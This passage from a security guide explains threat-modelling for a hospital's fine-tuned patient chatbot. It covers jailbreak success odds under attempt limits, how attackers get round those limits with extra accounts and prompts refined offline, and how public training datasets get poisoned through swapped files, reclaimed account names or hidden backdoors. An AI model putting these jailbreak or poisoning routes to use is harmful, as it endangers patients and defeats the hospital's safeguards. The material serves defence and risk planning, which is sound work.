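The row for the person responsible follows advice from the security company CrowdStrike, whose *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* warns that work on a risk will stall if nobody clearly owns it.

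### What a limit on attempts is worth

Blocking an account after ten suspicious messages sounds strict, and a simple calculation shows how much it might achieve. Suppose an attacker has a library of stored prompts and each one works 2.8% of the time, the average for Discord prompts in the tests by Gasmi and colleagues. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

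P = 1 − (1 − 0.028)^n

With 100 attempts, P is 94%. If the hospital blocks the account after ten, P falls to 25%.

The attacker can undo most of this by opening more accounts. Three accounts allow 30 attempts and raise the chance to 57%, and ten accounts bring it back to 94%. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which is very easy if all it takes is an email address.

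A hospital can prevent people from opening multiple accounts more easily than most companies can, because it already knows its patients. It could issue logins when people register in person, so anyone who wanted a second account would need a second patient's identity. MITRE also recommends checking people's identities before they can use a model. But patients who want anonymous advice, for example about sexual health, may stay away.

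The attempts are not independent, and assuming they are causes errors in both directions. All the attempts have the same target, so a filter that catches one prompt will probably catch others like it. Suppose half of all chatbots resist every prompt in the library and the other half comply 5.6% of the time. The average is still 2.8%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against only about 50% of chatbots, not 94%. With ten attempts, the figure is 22%, almost the same as under independence.

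But attackers don't pick prompts at random. They can start with the most promising one, reword it after a near miss, or test it on their own copy of the model until it works. A well-prepared attacker might succeed with the first message, and then the limit of ten wouldn't help. MITRE warns that fine-tuning can remove a model's earlier safety training, so the hospital's chatbot may also be easier to jailbreak than the commercial models in those tests.

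The percentages therefore show that a low success rate gives little protection when attempts are free, though they are not a forecast. The same formula helps judge reports of successful defences. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong (2026) reduced the success rate of attacks on one chatbot from 80% to 15% in a test environment. That is a large improvement, but at 15% per attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

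The limit works best against people who practise on the hospital's own chatbot, most of whom are curious users. It also affects innocent patients, because the filter that counts suspicious messages makes mistakes. One detector tested by Tehabsim and colleagues flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages from real users. At those rates, a patient would reach ten false alarms after about 37 to 86 ordinary messages. Questions about overdoses or strong painkillers are normal in a hospital, but a filter might flag them. The table therefore includes a staff review of blocked accounts, which would need to be quick.

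### Two questions about the dataset

The hospital can't do a similar calculation for the dataset, because nobody knows how likely a given public dataset is to be poisoned. It can still ask who can change the dataset, and whether the copy used for training is the one somebody checked.

More people can change a public dataset than its hub page suggests. The owner can, and so can anyone who has the owner's password. If the owner collected the questions and answers from a public forum, everyone who posted there wrote part of the dataset. An owner can also publish good data, wait until people rely on it and then replace it with poisoned data.

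MITRE describes a less obvious route, which opens when a dataset's owner deletes or renames their account. An attacker may then be able to register the old name and upload different files under it. A training program that looks up the dataset by name, without specifying a version, would download the attacker's files.

The second question matters even if the owner is honest. Suppose clinicians approve the dataset in March, and in May an engineer runs a program that automatically downloads the latest version and trains on it. The hospital has then trained on data that nobody there has read, despite the earlier check.

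The solution is to download the dataset once, record its checksum, have people read that copy, and train only on it. At half a minute per example, reading all 5,000 would take about 42 hours. The readers should be clinicians, since a wrong dose in a well-written answer would look fine to an engineer. Someone outside the training team should keep the checksum, so that no single employee can change both it and the data.

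Nagaraja and Bahsi use an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. In their tree, poisoning requires three conditions at once: access to the training data, a system that is still being retrained, and weak checks on the data. The hospital can't control who has access to a public dataset, but it controls the other two conditions. Later changes to the dataset can't affect the chatbot until the hospital retrains it, so the checks have to work each time the hospital retrains.

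Reading the data won't catch everything. Clarke and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour using examples that didn't visibly contain it. As a second check, the hospital could ask the model the same few hundred questions about medicines before and after fine-tuning, and have clinicians examine every answer that changed in substance. This could reveal bad advice on the subjects those questions cover, but would probably miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

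Abtahi and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, propose but have not tested a broader version of this comparison, in which staff investigate cases where different models or versions disagree. They reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems, many of them by insiders with routine access to data. They have not measured how long hospitals would take to detect poisoning, but they estimate that it would commonly take 6 to 12 months, which is a good reason to do most of the checking before the chatbot opens.

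Abtahi and colleagues also note that privacy laws can make poisoning harder to find, because they restrict the comparison of records across patients and hospitals. Chat logs will contain medical information, so the hospital should decide before opening which conversations staff may read and how long to keep them. Otherwise, it may have no lawful way to investigate a run of similar complaints.

### How threat-modelling methods go wrong

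The hospital could also follow a published method such as Microsoft's STRIDE, one of the best known. Analysts draw the parts of a system and the data that flows between them, then check each part for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

With this approach, analysts tend to miss threats to parts of the system they haven't drawn. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three methods designed for AI on a small company's system, which used language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with a widely used list of ten risks for language-model applications. They found data poisoning with all three methods but supply-chain threats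 with none, even though one method draws on MITRE's catalogue. None of the methods had a way to show components such as outside software libraries in the diagram.

A hospital using these methods might therefore worry about malicious text in patients' messages and overlook the hub that its dataset came from. The simplest remedy is to include the hub, the dataset and the original model in the diagram of the system. The test covered only one company, which rented its models rather than training its own, so the methods might work better elsewhere.

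Seven of the company's developers read the results and rated the methods. They preferred the one with its own software, and asked for templates, short training sessions and integration with the system they already used to assign work. They hadn't applied the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. Still, a hospital's IT staff would probably want similar things, and a threat model soon becomes inaccurate if nobody has time to update it.

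Other methods give each risk a score. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A misdiagnosis of a critical illness gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a score of 20, while mixing up two patients' information gets 3 for each, for a score of 9. These scores help a hospital decide what to fix first, but they can mislead, because a rare failure that could kill someone (1 × 5) gets the same score as a harmless one that is almost certain to happen (5 × 1).

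The likelihood score is also based on the easiest route to each outcome. For misdiagnosis, that route is a malicious prompt. If the hospital blocks it, another route, such as poisoned data, becomes the easiest, and the hospital has to score the risk again.

Scores also depend on assumptions that may not hold in another hospital. Nagaraja and Bahsi give model tampering, which includes poisoning, a likelihood of only 2 or 3 because they assume that the attacker has to break in or already work at the hospital. A saboteur who can edit a public dataset needs to do neither. Similarly, *LLM in the Middle*, a 2025 review, gives a threat a higher severity score once the attacker no longer needs special privileges. The hospital should therefore apply the reasoning behind a published score to its own system instead of copying the number.

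Nagaraja and Bahsi's second paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), adds defences to their attack trees and uses part of a standard scale for software flaws to rate how easily someone could carry out each attack. This makes the scores easier to compare, but they still depend on the same kinds of assumption.

The hospital can use MITRE's catalogue to check that it hasn't forgotten a type of attack. The catalogue is less useful for deciding which attacks matter most, and *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, stresses that the catalogue isn't a scoring system. The easiest mistake is to treat every technique as equally likely, which spreads money and attention over more than a hundred entries. CrowdStrike warns that some of them are theoretical or niche and recommends concentrating on those that fit the system. It is also a mistake to treat the catalogue as complete. The *Cisco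 Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for relying on documented attacks, which leaves gaps when threats change quickly.

MITRE's Secure AI project, a partnership with industry that began in 2024, has tried to make the catalogue easier to use. Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 account of the project describes a new filter that sorts techniques by maturity grade. A hospital would do better to first remove the techniques that don't apply to its system, and only then use the grades to help set priorities. If it showed only the "realized" techniques, it would miss the publication of poisoned datasets, the saboteur's main technique, because MITRE grades it as only "demonstrated". It would still see Evade AI Model, which is about fooling systems such as malware detectors and has little to do with a patient chatbot.

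Security teams often colour in the techniques they have covered on a chart of the catalogue. The hospital could colour in LLM Jailbreak as soon as it installed a filter, even if the filter missed every reworded prompt. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has developed a way to measure the depth and quality of detection for ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. CTID's *Blog Posts* present this method as an improvement on such charts. The hospital could do something similar by recording how many test attacks each control stopped.

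The Secure AI project has also produced instructions and code for simulating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The tester can choose which model to attack, so a hospital could run the simulation against its own model. The contributors included HCA Healthcare, a hospital company. In May the code was still awaiting public release. These first scenarios would not test for a poisoned dataset.

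Other methods are written for healthcare. *PROMISE TO MAP*, by Dougherty, Curry and colleagues, presents one from Omada Health, a digital health company. The team includes specialists in security, compliance, privacy and data science, and the hospital would need a similar mix, plus clinicians.

Every threat model also goes out of date. MITRE says it now updates its AI catalogue monthly and that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques involving AI. Instead of starting again each month, the hospital can check whether MITRE has changed any of the techniques in the table, which should take a few minutes. Changes at the hospital deserve more attention. If it lets the chatbot book appointments or renew prescriptions, for example, a jailbreak could do much more harm, even if attackers have learned nothing new.
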